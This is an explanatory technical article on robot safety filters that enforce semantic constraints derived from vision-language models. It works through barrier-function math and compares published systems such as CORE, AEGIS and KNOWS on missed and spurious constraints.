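# Robot safety filters that take their constraints from vision-language models

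## What a robot safety filter does and what a semantic constraint adds

A robot safety filter is a module between a robot's controller and its motors. It receives a nominal command from a planner, a learned policy or a human operator, and changes it only as much as needed to keep the robot within a set of states that its designers have defined as safe. Most filters enforce geometric and mechanical limits, such as keeping an arm from hitting walls or itself and keeping its joints within their limits. Since 2023, researchers have also derived rules from large language models (LLMs), which take in text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which also take in images, to cover hazards that have little to do with collisions.

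A robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee across a desk, and an open laptop lies on the straight line to its goal. A collision filter checks whether the arm or the mug will touch anything. The air above the laptop is empty, so the filter passes the command unchanged and the mug travels over the keyboard. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, using a cup of water, a laptop and some books. With a collision-only filter, the arm violated a constraint in 42% of time steps on average, compared with 59% with no filter.

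The collision filter lacks the rule "do not carry liquid over electronics". This rule is a semantic constraint, meaning that it depends on what the objects are and what they are for. The same path would be harmless if the gripper held a dry sponge instead of the mug.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as the avoidance of an unsafe subset of physical states, and they credit that compact definition with decades of progress. Semantic safety has no comparably compact definition. Their examples of semantically unsafe actions include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A depth camera can measure the blanket and the heater to the millimetre, but the measurements don't show that heaters get hot. Since a semantic mistake usually ends in physical damage, they place constraints on a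 spectrum rather than drawing a sharp border between the two kinds. A constraint's place on the spectrum depends on how much the judgement relies on context and how long the harm takes to arrive.

### The barrier condition

A filter can enforce a rule only once the rule is expressed as a set of safe states. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant, such as its joint angles or the position of its gripper. Control engineers describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. They want the controller to make the set forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it.

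Nagumo worked out the basic condition in the 1940s, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues recount in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). A set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when h does not fall at the boundary, that is, when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This puts no limit on the robot until the last instant. Demanding dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere goes too far the other way, because the robot could then never move closer to the boundary, even from across the room. The modern condition lies between the two:

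dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. If, at every state in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function (CBF).

Consider a one-dimensional example in which h is the distance in metres from a gripper to a forbidden region, and α(h) = 2h. A gripper that approaches at speed v has dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2h. At 0.2 m the limit is 0.4 m/s, so the filter cuts a nominal command of 0.6 m/s to 0.4 m/s and leaves a command of 0.3 m/s alone. At 0.05 m the limit is 0.1 m/s. If the operator starts at 0.2 m and keeps pushing towards the region, the distance shrinks to about 2.7 cm after one second and 0.4 cm after two, but never reaches zero. A smaller factor makes the filter more cautious: with α(h)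 = h, the gripper at 0.2 m may approach at only 0.2 m/s. If a bump leaves the gripper 5 cm inside the region, h is −0.05 and the original condition requires it to back out at 0.1 m/s or faster. Ames and colleagues count this return to the safe set as a practical strength, since noise and modelling errors push real robots out of it.

In two or three dimensions many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter needs a way to choose. At every control step it solves a small optimisation problem:

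minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u_nom is the nominal command and u the one that goes to the motors. For robots whose equations of motion are linear in the command, the constraint is a linear inequality in u. The problem is then a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve in real time. Suppose the gripper at 0.2 m has a nominal velocity of 0.6 m/s towards the region and 0.3 m/s parallel to its edge. The nearest permitted command is 0.4 m/s towards it and still 0.3 m/s along it. The filter trims only the dangerous component, and the mug slides past.

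Each further rule adds an inequality to the same problem, and the inequalities can conflict. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases in which safety constraints and actuator limits together leave no permitted command. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter therefore needs not only correct optimisation but also fresh state estimates, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a prepared safe fallback, such as stopping, for when the optimisation fails.

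### Reachability and predictive filters

The worked example assumed that the gripper can change speed instantly, but real machines have momentum. A gripper moving at 0.6 m/s that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs 18 cm to stop. If it is 10 cm from the forbidden region and heading toward it at that speed, it has not yet violated the constraint, but braking cannot keep it out.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes which states are lost in this way. For each state x, it finds V(x), the smallest margin to failure the robot will have if it acts as well as possible from then on. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The remaining states form the largest safe set that the rule and the dynamics allow, and the same computation yields the best avoiding action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), uses the example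 of a car on a race track, whose safe set shrinks inwards from the track's edge as its speed rises. The simplest reachability filter passes the nominal command while V is positive and switches to the avoiding action at the boundary. This filter intervenes as rarely as possible, but the motion becomes jerky if the controller keeps steering into the boundary. The larger drawback is the computation needed to find V, which the classical method does on a grid over all states. With 50 points per variable, the grid has 125,000 nodes for a cart with a position and a heading, but about 780 billion for an arm with seven joint angles. Engineers have mostly done this computation offline, though *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor.

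A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan at every step instead of computing the safe set. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the plan starts with a command as close as possible to the nominal one, satisfies all constraints for a fixed number of steps, and ends in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the robot safe from then on. For the mug, the terminal set could be the arm at rest beside the laptop with the mug upright. The filter passes the nominal command if it can begin such a plan, and otherwise makes the smallest change that works. If the search finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the last plan it found, which still leads to the terminal set if the model of the robot is accurate. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints. A predictive filter suits rules that arrive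 while the robot is running because it doesn't need a new value function for each rule, but it has to finish planning within the control step.

### From a rule in words to a motor command

All these filters need to be given a set of forbidden states. For a wall, a map or a depth sensor can supply it. For the coffee and the laptop, a model must produce the rule, perception must ground it in the robot's coordinates, and the filter must enforce the result. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps reasoning, grounding and enforcement, and presents CORE, a system that uses them to steer mobile robots. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) divides the work in the same way into a language module, a perception module and a safety filter.

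*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles almost exactly the case of the mug. The VLM receives a camera image and the instruction to move the coffee cup next to the laptop. It returns a short record listing the cup, the laptop, a spill hazard and the spatial relation "avoid above". An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which is not limited to a fixed list of object classes, then finds the laptop's pixels from its name. The software uses depth data to convert those pixels into points in space and extends the points upwards into a pillar. Finally, it corrects the arm's motion around the pillar with a method called obstacle modulation, though a barrier function would work as well. With h as the distance from the cup to the pillar, the calculation for the gripper at 0.2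 m applies unchanged, even though the pillar is empty air and not a solid obstacle.

A few systems merge steps. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a reachability filter that takes the rule in words as a direct input, so one learned model handles both grounding and enforcement. When the steps stay separate, an engineer can inspect the record and the pillar individually to see which was wrong. The filter can't make that check, and it keeps the mug out of whatever region it receives, whether or not the laptop is there.

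### Missed and spurious constraints

The true safe set contains the states that are acceptable to the people concerned. A filter can enforce only the inferred safe set, which contains the states that the perception and language models classify as safe. The two sets can differ, so any guarantee of forward invariance depends on how well they match. The semantic filter of Brunke and colleagues reduced violations to 0% of time steps, but they counted violations against constraints that their own LLM and perception system had generated.

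*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the mismatch between the failure set "in the human's mind" and the inferred one by comparing their areas in a simulated home gym. When the instruction was to avoid the "floormat and weights", the inferred area was 0.83 times the true one, so at least 17% of the true region stayed open to the robot. When the instruction named an "exercise station", the ratio was 4.04, and the robot treated most of the room as off limits.

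The two results illustrate the two ways a semantic constraint can be wrong. A constraint is missed when the model fails to produce a rule that should apply, or when perception grounds the rule in too small a region. A constraint is spurious when the rule should not apply, or when perception grounds it in too large a region, so that it blocks acceptable motion. A single fault can cause both errors. For example, if the pillar meant to cover a laptop is placed 10 cm too far to the left, it leaves a strip of keyboard exposed on the right and blocks harmless desk space on the left.

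Missed and spurious constraints cause different problems. If the vision-language model misses a constraint, the filter has nothing to enforce, so it passes the nominal command unchanged and raises no alarm. The error may go unnoticed until the robot spills coffee on the keyboard. A spurious constraint usually delays the task or prevents it, because the arm takes a detour or stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a barrier filter can create new resting points, some of them stable, where a robot settles short of its goal and stays. Somebody will at least notice a stuck arm. But a spurious constraint can also cause harm if it blocks the space above the laptop when that is the arm's only way to pull back from a person's hand.

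Reducing missed hazards may increase wrong rejections, and vice versa. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues test for both errors, using scenes that contain a real hazard and "safe variants" in which, for example, a cube replaces the coffee cup. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7% of hazards but wrongly rejected 10.9% of tasks outright. When it had to select from a fixed set of safety functions, wrong rejections fell to 0.8% but missed hazards rose to 23.6%. GPT-6 did not show this tradeoff, missing under 4% of hazards and wrongly rejecting no tasks in either format.

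### Who supplies the rule

A designer can write the rules in advance. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes Safety Chip, which checks the actions an LLM proposes against written constraints. Safety Chip first translates the constraints into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually be true. Engineers can review such rules before the robot moves, but they cannot write enough of them to cover a home or a hospital, and Sinha and colleagues call a full list infeasible.

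A user can state the rule on the spot. In experiments by Santos and colleagues, a person tells the robot not to drive over an expensive rug, which an obstacle map would not distinguish from the floor. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a nurse asks a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. Such rules can be personal and temporary. They also depend on someone being present, foreseeing the hazard and wording the rule well, and the exercise station shows how much the wording matters.

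The model can also produce the rule without anyone stating it. Brunke and colleagues give their LLM a description of the scene and of what the gripper holds, while Sosa Guzmán and colleagues give their VLM a camera image and the task instruction. Both models infer the hazard from these inputs. This means nobody has to think of the laptop in advance, but nobody has checked the rule either, unless the system requires a person to confirm it before the robot acts. Ravichandran and colleagues combine the two approaches. A person gives the robot a general guideline, such as "follow pedestrian social norms", and the VLM infers from the camera images what that requires in a particular corridor.

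## Building barrier functions from detected objects and 3D maps

A barrier function, h, assigns a number to every position the gripper could take. An instruction such as "do not carry water over the laptop" contains no numbers, so the software has to locate the laptop, give the forbidden region a shape, and derive h from that shape. Brunke and colleagues fit a smooth surface to each object on a table. Ravichandran and colleagues, whose CORE system steers a mobile robot through unfamiliar buildings, divide the floor into square cells and measure how far the robot is from the nearest unsafe one.

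### From camera images to named objects

Brunke and colleagues' pipeline starts with 50 to 200 images from an RGB-D camera, which records colour and depth. A tracking algorithm estimates where the camera was for each image. A segmentation model then divides each image into masks, ideally one per object, and the depth values turn each mask into a cloud of 3D points.

The laptop appears in many of these images, so the software has to merge its point clouds into one object. It compares the clouds' positions and appearance. For appearance, it uses CLIP, a model that maps pictures and phrases to vectors so that a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar vectors. The software merges clouds that lie in the same place and have similar vectors.

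The software also uses the CLIP vector to name the object. It compares the vector with those for the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset with 200 labelled kinds of indoor object, and picks the closest match. CLIP accepts any phrase, but this step limits the map to the names on the list, so an object missing from the list still gets the listed name that scores highest. The LLM receives this name, so if the map lists the laptop as a book, the LLM will judge what is safe to carry over a book.

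The software then queries GPT-4o about each object in the scene to determine which of 12 spatial relations to the held object, such as "above", "under" and "around", would be unsafe. It queries each combination of object and relation separately, repeats the query and takes the majority answer. Each relation judged unsafe yields a triple such as (cup of water, laptop, above). The team also tested a cluttered scene with 17 objects, which has 204 combinations before repeats. Further queries determine whether the gripper may rotate and whether the arm should approach an object with extra caution.

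### The column above the laptop

To represent "above", the software copies the laptop's point cloud and raises the copy beyond the robot's reach. It then fits one closed surface around the original and the copy together. The surface is a superquadric, a shape that can vary between an ellipsoid and something close to a box:

g(x, y, z) = ( |x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁)

Here x, y and z are the gripper's coordinates measured from the centre of the shape along its own axes, and a, b and c are the half-lengths along those axes. The exponent ε₂ sets how square the column looks from above, and ε₁ sets how straight its sides are. The value of g is below 1 inside the shape, exactly 1 on the surface and above 1 outside, so the barrier is

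h = g − 1

A tall column needs straight sides to cover the laptop at its lower end without bulging far beyond it higher up. With ε₁ = 1 the vertical profile is an ellipse, which narrows to 44% of its full width nine tenths of the way from the centre to the bottom. With ε₁ = 0.2 the column keeps 96% of its width at the same depth. An open laptop is also L-shaped, so a single superquadric would enclose the empty space in front of the screen. Brunke and colleagues therefore fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen.

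Unlike the distance in the earlier example, this h has no unit, which affects how fast the arm may move. Suppose the column has a half-width of 20 cm, the gripper is 10 cm outside it at the height of its centre, and α(h) = 2h. If h were the distance in metres, the filter would allow an approach at 0.20 m/s. For the ellipsoid, h is 1.25 and falls at a rate of 15 per metre as the gripper approaches, so the limit is 2 × 1.25 / 15, or about 0.17 m/s. For the column with ε₁ = 0.2, h is about 57 but falls at about 1,920 per metre, so the limit is only 0.06 m/s. All three barriers keep the gripper out, and their limits converge close to the surface. But making the column more box-like makes the arm slow down earlier, and the engineer has to account for this when choosing α.

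The semantic barrier also checks only one point, the position of the end effector. A mug is several centimetres wide, so if no part of it may pass over the keyboard, the column must be widened to account for the mug's size.

### The full quadratic programme and its tests

The arm in these experiments, a Franka FR3, has seven joints, and the filter chooses their velocities u. A matrix J(q), the Jacobian, converts joint velocities into the velocity of the gripper when the joints are at angles q. The rate of change of the semantic barrier is therefore ∇h_sem · J(q)u, which is linear in u. The filter solves this problem at every step:

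minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + w · L(q, u)

subject to

dh_sem/dt ≥ −α_sem(h_sem)

dh_env/dt ≥ −α_env(h_env)

dh_self/dt ≥ −α_self(h_self)

dh_lim/dt ≥ −α_lim(h_lim)

The four lines cover the semantic regions, collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the arm with itself, and the limits on joint angles and speeds. Each line stands for several inequalities, such as one per forbidden column. The extra term w · L penalises rotation when the held object could spill, and the LLM's answers about caution change α. The collision barriers h_env use superquadrics fitted to the same point clouds without the upward extension. They don't depend on the objects' names, so if CLIP mistakes the laptop for a book, the arm may carry water over it but will still avoid hitting it.

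Brunke and colleagues ran the filter at 45 Hz and tested it on eight combinations of scene and held object. They tested each method on 40 teleoperated trajectories, five per combination. Averaged over the combinations, the arm violated at least one constraint in 46% of time steps with no filter, 30% with a geometric filter and 0% with the semantic filter. The geometric filter was sufficient in three combinations, such as moving a dry sponge around books. It did worst with a cup of water among the same books, where the arm violated at least one constraint in 65% of time steps.

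That 0% is good evidence that the quadratic programme can enforce several kinds of constraint on a real arm in real time. It covers only constraints that the system itself generated, so the trajectories don't test whether those were the right constraints.

In a small user study of a bottle-transport task, operators completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the filter reduced the share of time in violation from 5% to 0%.

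The team also applied the filter to the output of learned controllers in a real kitchen. They trained diffusion policies, which generate motions by gradually refining random noise, on five transport tasks involving fragile items, fire hazards and electrical hazards. The filter stopped the arm from placing a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The trials, five per task, show that the filter can work with a learned policy. The paper reports them only as distributions of barrier values, so their failure rate can't be compared with that of the teleoperated tests.

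### Counting safe and unsafe points on a grid

The method of Brunke and colleagues assumes that the scene is static except for the robot and what it holds. A mobile robot entering an unfamiliar building has no finished map, so Ravichandran and colleagues build the safe set as the robot drives.

In CORE, the VLM looks at the current camera image and returns two lists of predicates, one for safe areas and one for unsafe areas. A predicate pairs an object class with a spatial operator, as in ON(floor) or AROUND(wet_floor_sign). An open-vocabulary segmentation model, SAM 3, finds the pixels of each class. Simple image operations then turn each predicate into a set of pixels:

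- ON selects the pixels of a surface that is meant for travel, such as a sidewalk.
- NEAR selects the pixels of a solid obstacle and, despite its name, adds no buffer.
- AROUND selects the object and widens its outline, for hazards that make their surroundings dangerous.
- BETWEEN fills the space that several objects enclose, such as the gaps in a row of traffic cones.

The software combines all the safe pixel sets and removes any pixels that belong to an unsafe set. It treats the pixels that remain as safe and all others in the image as unsafe.

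AROUND widens the outline by a fixed number of pixels, so the buffer gets wider the farther away the object is. The widening kernel is 50 pixels across, which spans about 27 cm at a distance of 3 m and 63 cm at 7 m with the camera on the team's real robot. If the kernel is centred, half of that span lies on each side of the outline. The added pixels also may not show the floor beside the sign. Those just above the sign in the image may show a wall several metres behind it, and the software will place that part of the buffer at the wall.

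Depth data then converts the pixels into points, which the software drops into a grid of 20 cm cells. It keeps a running count of safe and unsafe points in each cell and estimates

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

A cell with 12 safe points and 8 unsafe ones has an estimate of 0.6. CORE treats any cell at or above 0.5 as safe, including this one. Counting points stops a single noisy image from changing the map, but it also slows corrections. If the VLM misses a wet-floor sign for several frames, a cell near the sign may collect 300 safe points. The cell will stay marked safe until it has more than 300 unsafe points.

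The barrier h(x) is the signed distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside. The software can look up the nearest edge cell for a region of any shape without fitting a surface, and the direction away from that cell is the gradient the filter needs. CORE uses α(h) = 0.25h, so at 1 m from the edge the robot may approach at up to 0.25 m/s. The robot's top speed in these tests was 0.35 m/s, so the filter starts to slow a direct approach at 1.4 m from the edge.

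Because the map keeps changing, a cell can become unsafe while the robot is on it. Then h immediately becomes negative, even though the robot has satisfied every constraint it was given. Ravichandran and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that perception identifies an unsafe region before the robot enters it, and they give a probabilistic analysis of how often perception will fail to do so.

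### Where CORE's failures came from

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six of the twelve tasks, the nominal controller steered the robot where it should not go, for example through a line of cones, within a metre of a working forklift, or across grass beside a sidewalk. In the other six, the controller behaved acceptably and the filter had to avoid intervening. They ran each method five times on every task, for 60 trials per method.

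| Method | Harmless tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules given in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 59 of 60 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 57 of 60 |
| Rules written by an LLM before the start | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 33 of 60 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 60 |

The most informative comparison is with rules written before the start. That baseline used the same safety instructions and the same filter, but its LLM had to write the rules without seeing the building. The resulting rules were generic, such as avoiding anything that indicates a hazard, and worked only where the danger was obvious. They didn't cover specifics such as the forklift in one of the warehouse's aisles.

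CORE had two failures of context, in which the VLM supplied the wrong rules, and one of grounding. Enforcement never failed. In one of the context failures, a wet-floor sign was visible in the camera image, but the VLM listed only the floor, a trash can and a table. Its output also included the explanation that no AROUND predicate was necessary because there were no hazards. The grounding failure came from noise in the depth data, which created "ghost obstacles" that blocked the robot during a harmless task.

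The researchers then tested CORE in a laboratory on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. It succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, 13 of 15 for harmless tasks and 13 of 15 for unsafe ones. Obstacle avoidance alone again prevented none of the unsafe tasks. In one of CORE's four failures, the VLM produced an overly strict rule. The paper attributes the others to misplaced constraints and misdetected objects, although the percentages in its table do not match whole numbers of trials. Spot's depth data was so noisy and sparse that the team had to estimate depth from the colour image with a separate model and scale the result to match the sensor.

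Grounding thus caused one failure in 60 simulated trials and apparently three in 30 real ones. These counts are too small to give precise rates. Even the overall success rate in the real trials, 26 of 30, has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%, and those trials were five repeats of six tasks, which provide less information than 30 different tasks would. It is still plausible that grounding fails more often in real trials, because a simulator supplies much cleaner depth data than a real camera.

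### Choosing which objects count as obstacles

Some filters enforce only collision avoidance and use a vision-language model to determine which objects the robot should avoid and which it should touch. This distinction matters for filters that work with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are learned policies that convert camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. A geometric filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop such a policy from picking anything up.

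*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer called AEGIS after an existing VLA model. A VLM uses the instruction and its view of the scene to name the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. A detector draws a box around it, and depth data from two viewpoints turns the box into a point cloud. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier h is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

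The team tested AEGIS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 episodes in which everyday objects obstruct the robot. Adding AEGIS to the policy π0.5 raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, from which the policy may fail to recover.

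Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, despite a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the VLM has picked the right object and that both ellipsoids enclose what they represent. Discarding the fifth of the points farthest from the centre can break the second assumption, since on a frying pan those points are mostly the handle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to overly aggressive filtering and to misidentified and misplaced obstacles. The system protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

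AEGIS identifies its obstacle from an initial view, so its region is out of date as soon as the obstacle moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the separate VLM with attention weights from the policy itself. A VLA model contains many attention heads, which weight different parts of the image. In π0.5, the team found one head whose weights concentrate on the object that the policy is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, scores each object by adding up that head's weights within the object's outline over recent frames and dividing the sum by the outline's area. It treats the highest-scoring object as the target and every other tracked object as an obstacle. If no object scores clearly higher than the rest, it treats them all as obstacles, including the intended target.

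Park and colleagues extended SafeLIBERO with obstacles that move during the episode. On average across the four task groups, the arm collided in 27% of these episodes with KNOWS and in 71% with a filter that fixed its obstacle at the start. When the obstacles stood still, the arm collided in 21% of episodes with the fixed filter and in 27% with KNOWS. The fixed filter stood in for AEGIS and took its obstacle from the simulator's data, so it made none of the identification errors that a VLM would.

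The attention signal indicates where the policy is heading, which may be toward the wrong object. These averages do not isolate this more basic limit. If π0.5 reaches for a wine glass when it should take the bowl, its attention will probably be on the glass, and KNOWS would then remove the glass from the list of obstacles. The barrier is also weaker than a formal certificate, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They merge two separation conditions into one to simplify the calculation, and call the result a practical safety margin.

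Neither filter can express "above", because the forbidden region ends at the ellipsoid around the object.

### Larger margins around riskier objects

Another approach keeps a single distance field for the whole scene and makes some objects larger in it. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with one ordinary video camera and no depth sensor. One model reconstructs the scene's geometry from the video, and another assigns a class to every pixel. As the camera moves, the system chooses the class of each part of the map by a vote over repeated observations.

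The software then expands each occupied region by a margin that depends on its class. It computes the field from these expanded regions, as a 3D grid in which every cell holds the distance to the nearest expanded region. The barrier h is the value at the robot's position. Suppose a box and a person are both 50 cm away, and the person has a margin of 15 cm while the box has none. Then h is 0.50 for the box and 0.35 for the person, so the same filter slows the robot earlier for the person. At run time the filter needs only a grid lookup, which took about 2 ms per step in simulation.

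In a test, human operators drove a small wheeled robot towards a basketball and towards a dog, 12 times each. The filter first intervened at 36 cm from the ball and at 56 cm from the dog. The robot came no closer than 14 cm to the ball and 41 cm to the dog. Zhang and colleagues chose the margins in advance, so the experiment shows that a label can change the robot's behaviour, but not that a model can work out how much room a dog needs.

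Their simulations test the geometry more than the semantics, since the team assigned objects to risk groups by size. Over 486 trajectories in scanned indoor scenes, the larger margins reduced collisions with "high-risk" objects from 14.6% to 11.6%, but in that group the robot covered only 53% of the way to its goal, down from 67%. Collisions over all groups fell only from 21.8% to 20.0%. The filter used the reconstructed map while the evaluation used an accurate model of the scene, so reconstruction errors are a likely reason why a fifth of the trajectories still ended in a collision.

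The five systems take different inputs from their models and turn them into different regions:

| System | What the model supplies | Region to avoid | Barrier h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Unsafe relations between held and scene objects | Superquadric, such as a column over the object | g − 1, without a unit |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Predicates for safe and unsafe areas | Unsafe cells of a floor grid | Signed distance |
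| Hu and colleagues | The name of one obstacle | Ellipsoid around that obstacle | Distance between ellipsoids |
| Park and colleagues | The policy's current target | Ellipsoids around all other tracked objects | Approximate separation |
| Zhang and colleagues | A class for every pixel | Objects enlarged by a preset margin | Distance in the field |

The methods also differ in how they treat an object that no model has named correctly. In Brunke and colleagues' method, the object keeps its collision barrier and loses only its semantic rule. In CORE, an unnamed object on the floor is not part of any safe surface, so its pixels stay unsafe, but the floor around it becomes available to the robot. Zhang and colleagues' software can delete regions whose class is not on a list of relevant obstacles. This keeps clutter out of the map, but a wrong label can remove a solid object from the collision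 filter. AEGIS protects only against the one obstacle that its VLM has named.

### What a scene graph adds to a list of objects

From a list of objects, the LLM can learn that the kitchen contains a stove, a knob and a spray can, but not that the knob controls the stove or that the burner is off. A 3D scene graph stores such facts. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a set of nodes and edges tied to a 3D map. A node is usually an object, a part of an object or a room, and it can have attributes such as a material or an open or closed state. An edge records a relationship, such as "contained in", "is part of" or "controls". Many graphs also have layers, so that a cup belongs to a room and the room to a floor of the building.

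This extra structure could make a safety filter's rules more specific. With only a list, the safest rule is to keep the spray can away from the stove at all times. With a state and a "controls" edge, the rule could apply only while the burner is on or still hot. A "contained in" edge could show that a laptop is inside a closed drawer and needs no column above it. A room node could provide the boundary for a rule about patients' rooms, even where no single object marks it. The filter would still need a shape for each of these rules, because an edge is a label and has no extent in space.

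Brunke and colleagues build their object map with techniques from ConceptGraphs, a scene-graph system. However, they pass the LLM only one scene object at a time, with a general description of the scene. This works for rules about the held object and one other object. The LLM would have to infer any rule about how two scene objects relate to each other from the general description.

Graphs also introduce new errors. Rotondi and colleagues explain that most systems chain several perception models together, and that early errors lead to missing, duplicated or fragmented nodes. If a laptop is missing from the graph, the barrier function lacks a constraint it needs, and a duplicate left behind after someone has moved the laptop adds a spurious one. If the map splits the laptop into two fragments and mislabels one, the column covers only part of the keyboard. Edges inherit all these errors, and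 some edges are also hard to infer. A light switch, for example, gives little visual evidence of which lamp it controls. The survey also notes that most systems for changing scenes keep a single estimate of the world, so a filter would have no information about which nodes are doubtful.

Common measures of map quality can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Intersection over union, for example, is the area shared by the detected and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. A detected region that misses a tenth of a laptop scores 0.90, the same as one that covers the whole laptop plus an extra 11% of its area, but only the first leaves part of the laptop unprotected.

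### Thin, transparent and hidden objects

All these barriers depend on points in space, so weaknesses in the sensors or in data cleaning affect them too. The experiments above don't test the difficult cases separately, but how each pipeline works indicates where they would arise.

Averaging over a cell can hide thin objects. A 1 cm cable lying straight across one of CORE's 20 cm cells covers 5% of the cell. Even if the VLM names the cable and the segmentation is perfect, about 95% of the cell's points will be floor, and the cell will easily pass the threshold of 0.5. An AROUND predicate would help by widening the cable before the software counts the points. A table leg is less of a problem because the points along its whole height fall into the same few cells.

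Transparent objects can cause the software to put a barrier in the wrong place. Many depth sensors receive little or no signal from clear glass and measure the surface behind it. Even if a segmentation model outlines a glass vase correctly in the colour image and CLIP names it correctly, the depth values inside the outline can belong to the wall behind it. The software then builds the barrier at the wall and leaves the vase unprotected. This error is hard to notice from the model's output alone because the name and the rule are both correct.

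A hidden object produces no points, and a half-hidden one produces a region that is too small. Taking many images from different positions, as Brunke and colleagues do, reduces the problem for a static table. CORE discards all measurements closer than 3 m, because nearby obstacles block the view and mislead the VLM, and all those beyond 7 m, where the depth estimates get worse. If a wet-floor sign around a corner first comes into view 2 m away, the robot cannot add it to the grid from there. KNOWS keeps using an object's last known position while the arm blocks the camera's view of it, which is correct only if the object does not move.

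Some scene graphs include nodes for things that the robot has not seen but that are likely to be present, such as objects that usually occur with those already found in a room. Rotondi and colleagues call these "blind nodes". A filter could use them to make the robot approach unseen space more cautiously, but this would also create more spurious constraints. Each of the five filters builds its semantic regions only from objects that its sensors have detected.

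## Limits on orientation, speed and handling

Under the instruction "keep the cup upright", the gripper may go anywhere as long as the cup stays level, so no forbidden column or grid cell can represent the rule. The same is true of "slow down near people" and "don't point the knife at anyone". To enforce such rules, the filter has to limit quantities such as the gripper's angle, speed or acceleration.

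### Keeping a cup upright

In Brunke and colleagues' system, if the LLM rules out rotation for a held object, the software stores the gripper's orientation at pick-up as the reference. This works without a model of the object, because a cup that stood upright on the table stays upright as long as the gripper keeps that orientation.

The paper first writes the rule as a bound:

Δψ_min ≤ r − ψ ≤ Δψ_max

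Here r is the rotation, given as three angles, that would return the gripper to its reference orientation, and ψ is the rotation the command will produce during the next control step. The bound keeps r − ψ, the error that will remain after that step, within a tolerance.

In practice, Brunke and colleagues replace the bound with a penalty to make the optimisation "less prone to infeasibility". The formula suggests how the bound could cause trouble. If a bump leaves the cup 2° outside the tolerance, the very next step has to remove those 2°. At 45 steps per second, the gripper would have to turn at 90° per second, and there may be no command that does this within the other limits. The penalty is the term w · L in their quadratic programme:

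w₁‖r − ψ‖² + w₂‖ψ‖²

The first part pulls the gripper back to its reference orientation, and the second discourages fast rotation. The weights on both parts are zero when the object may rotate freely, as with a dry sponge.

A penalty discourages tipping but cannot guarantee that the cup will stay within a given angle. Suppose an operator keeps commanding a rotation at speed ω about one horizontal axis. The cup stops turning when the penalty cancels the command, at a tilt of ω/(w₁Δt), where Δt is the length of a control step. With an illustrative weight of w₁ = 45 and 45 steps per second, a command of 0.5 rad/s tips the cup by 0.5 rad, or 29°. Raising the weight to 450 reduces the tilt to 2.9°, but doubling the commanded speed still doubles the tilt. The filter also allows tipping, despite the penalty, whenever a hard constraint such as avoiding a collision requires the gripper to turn.

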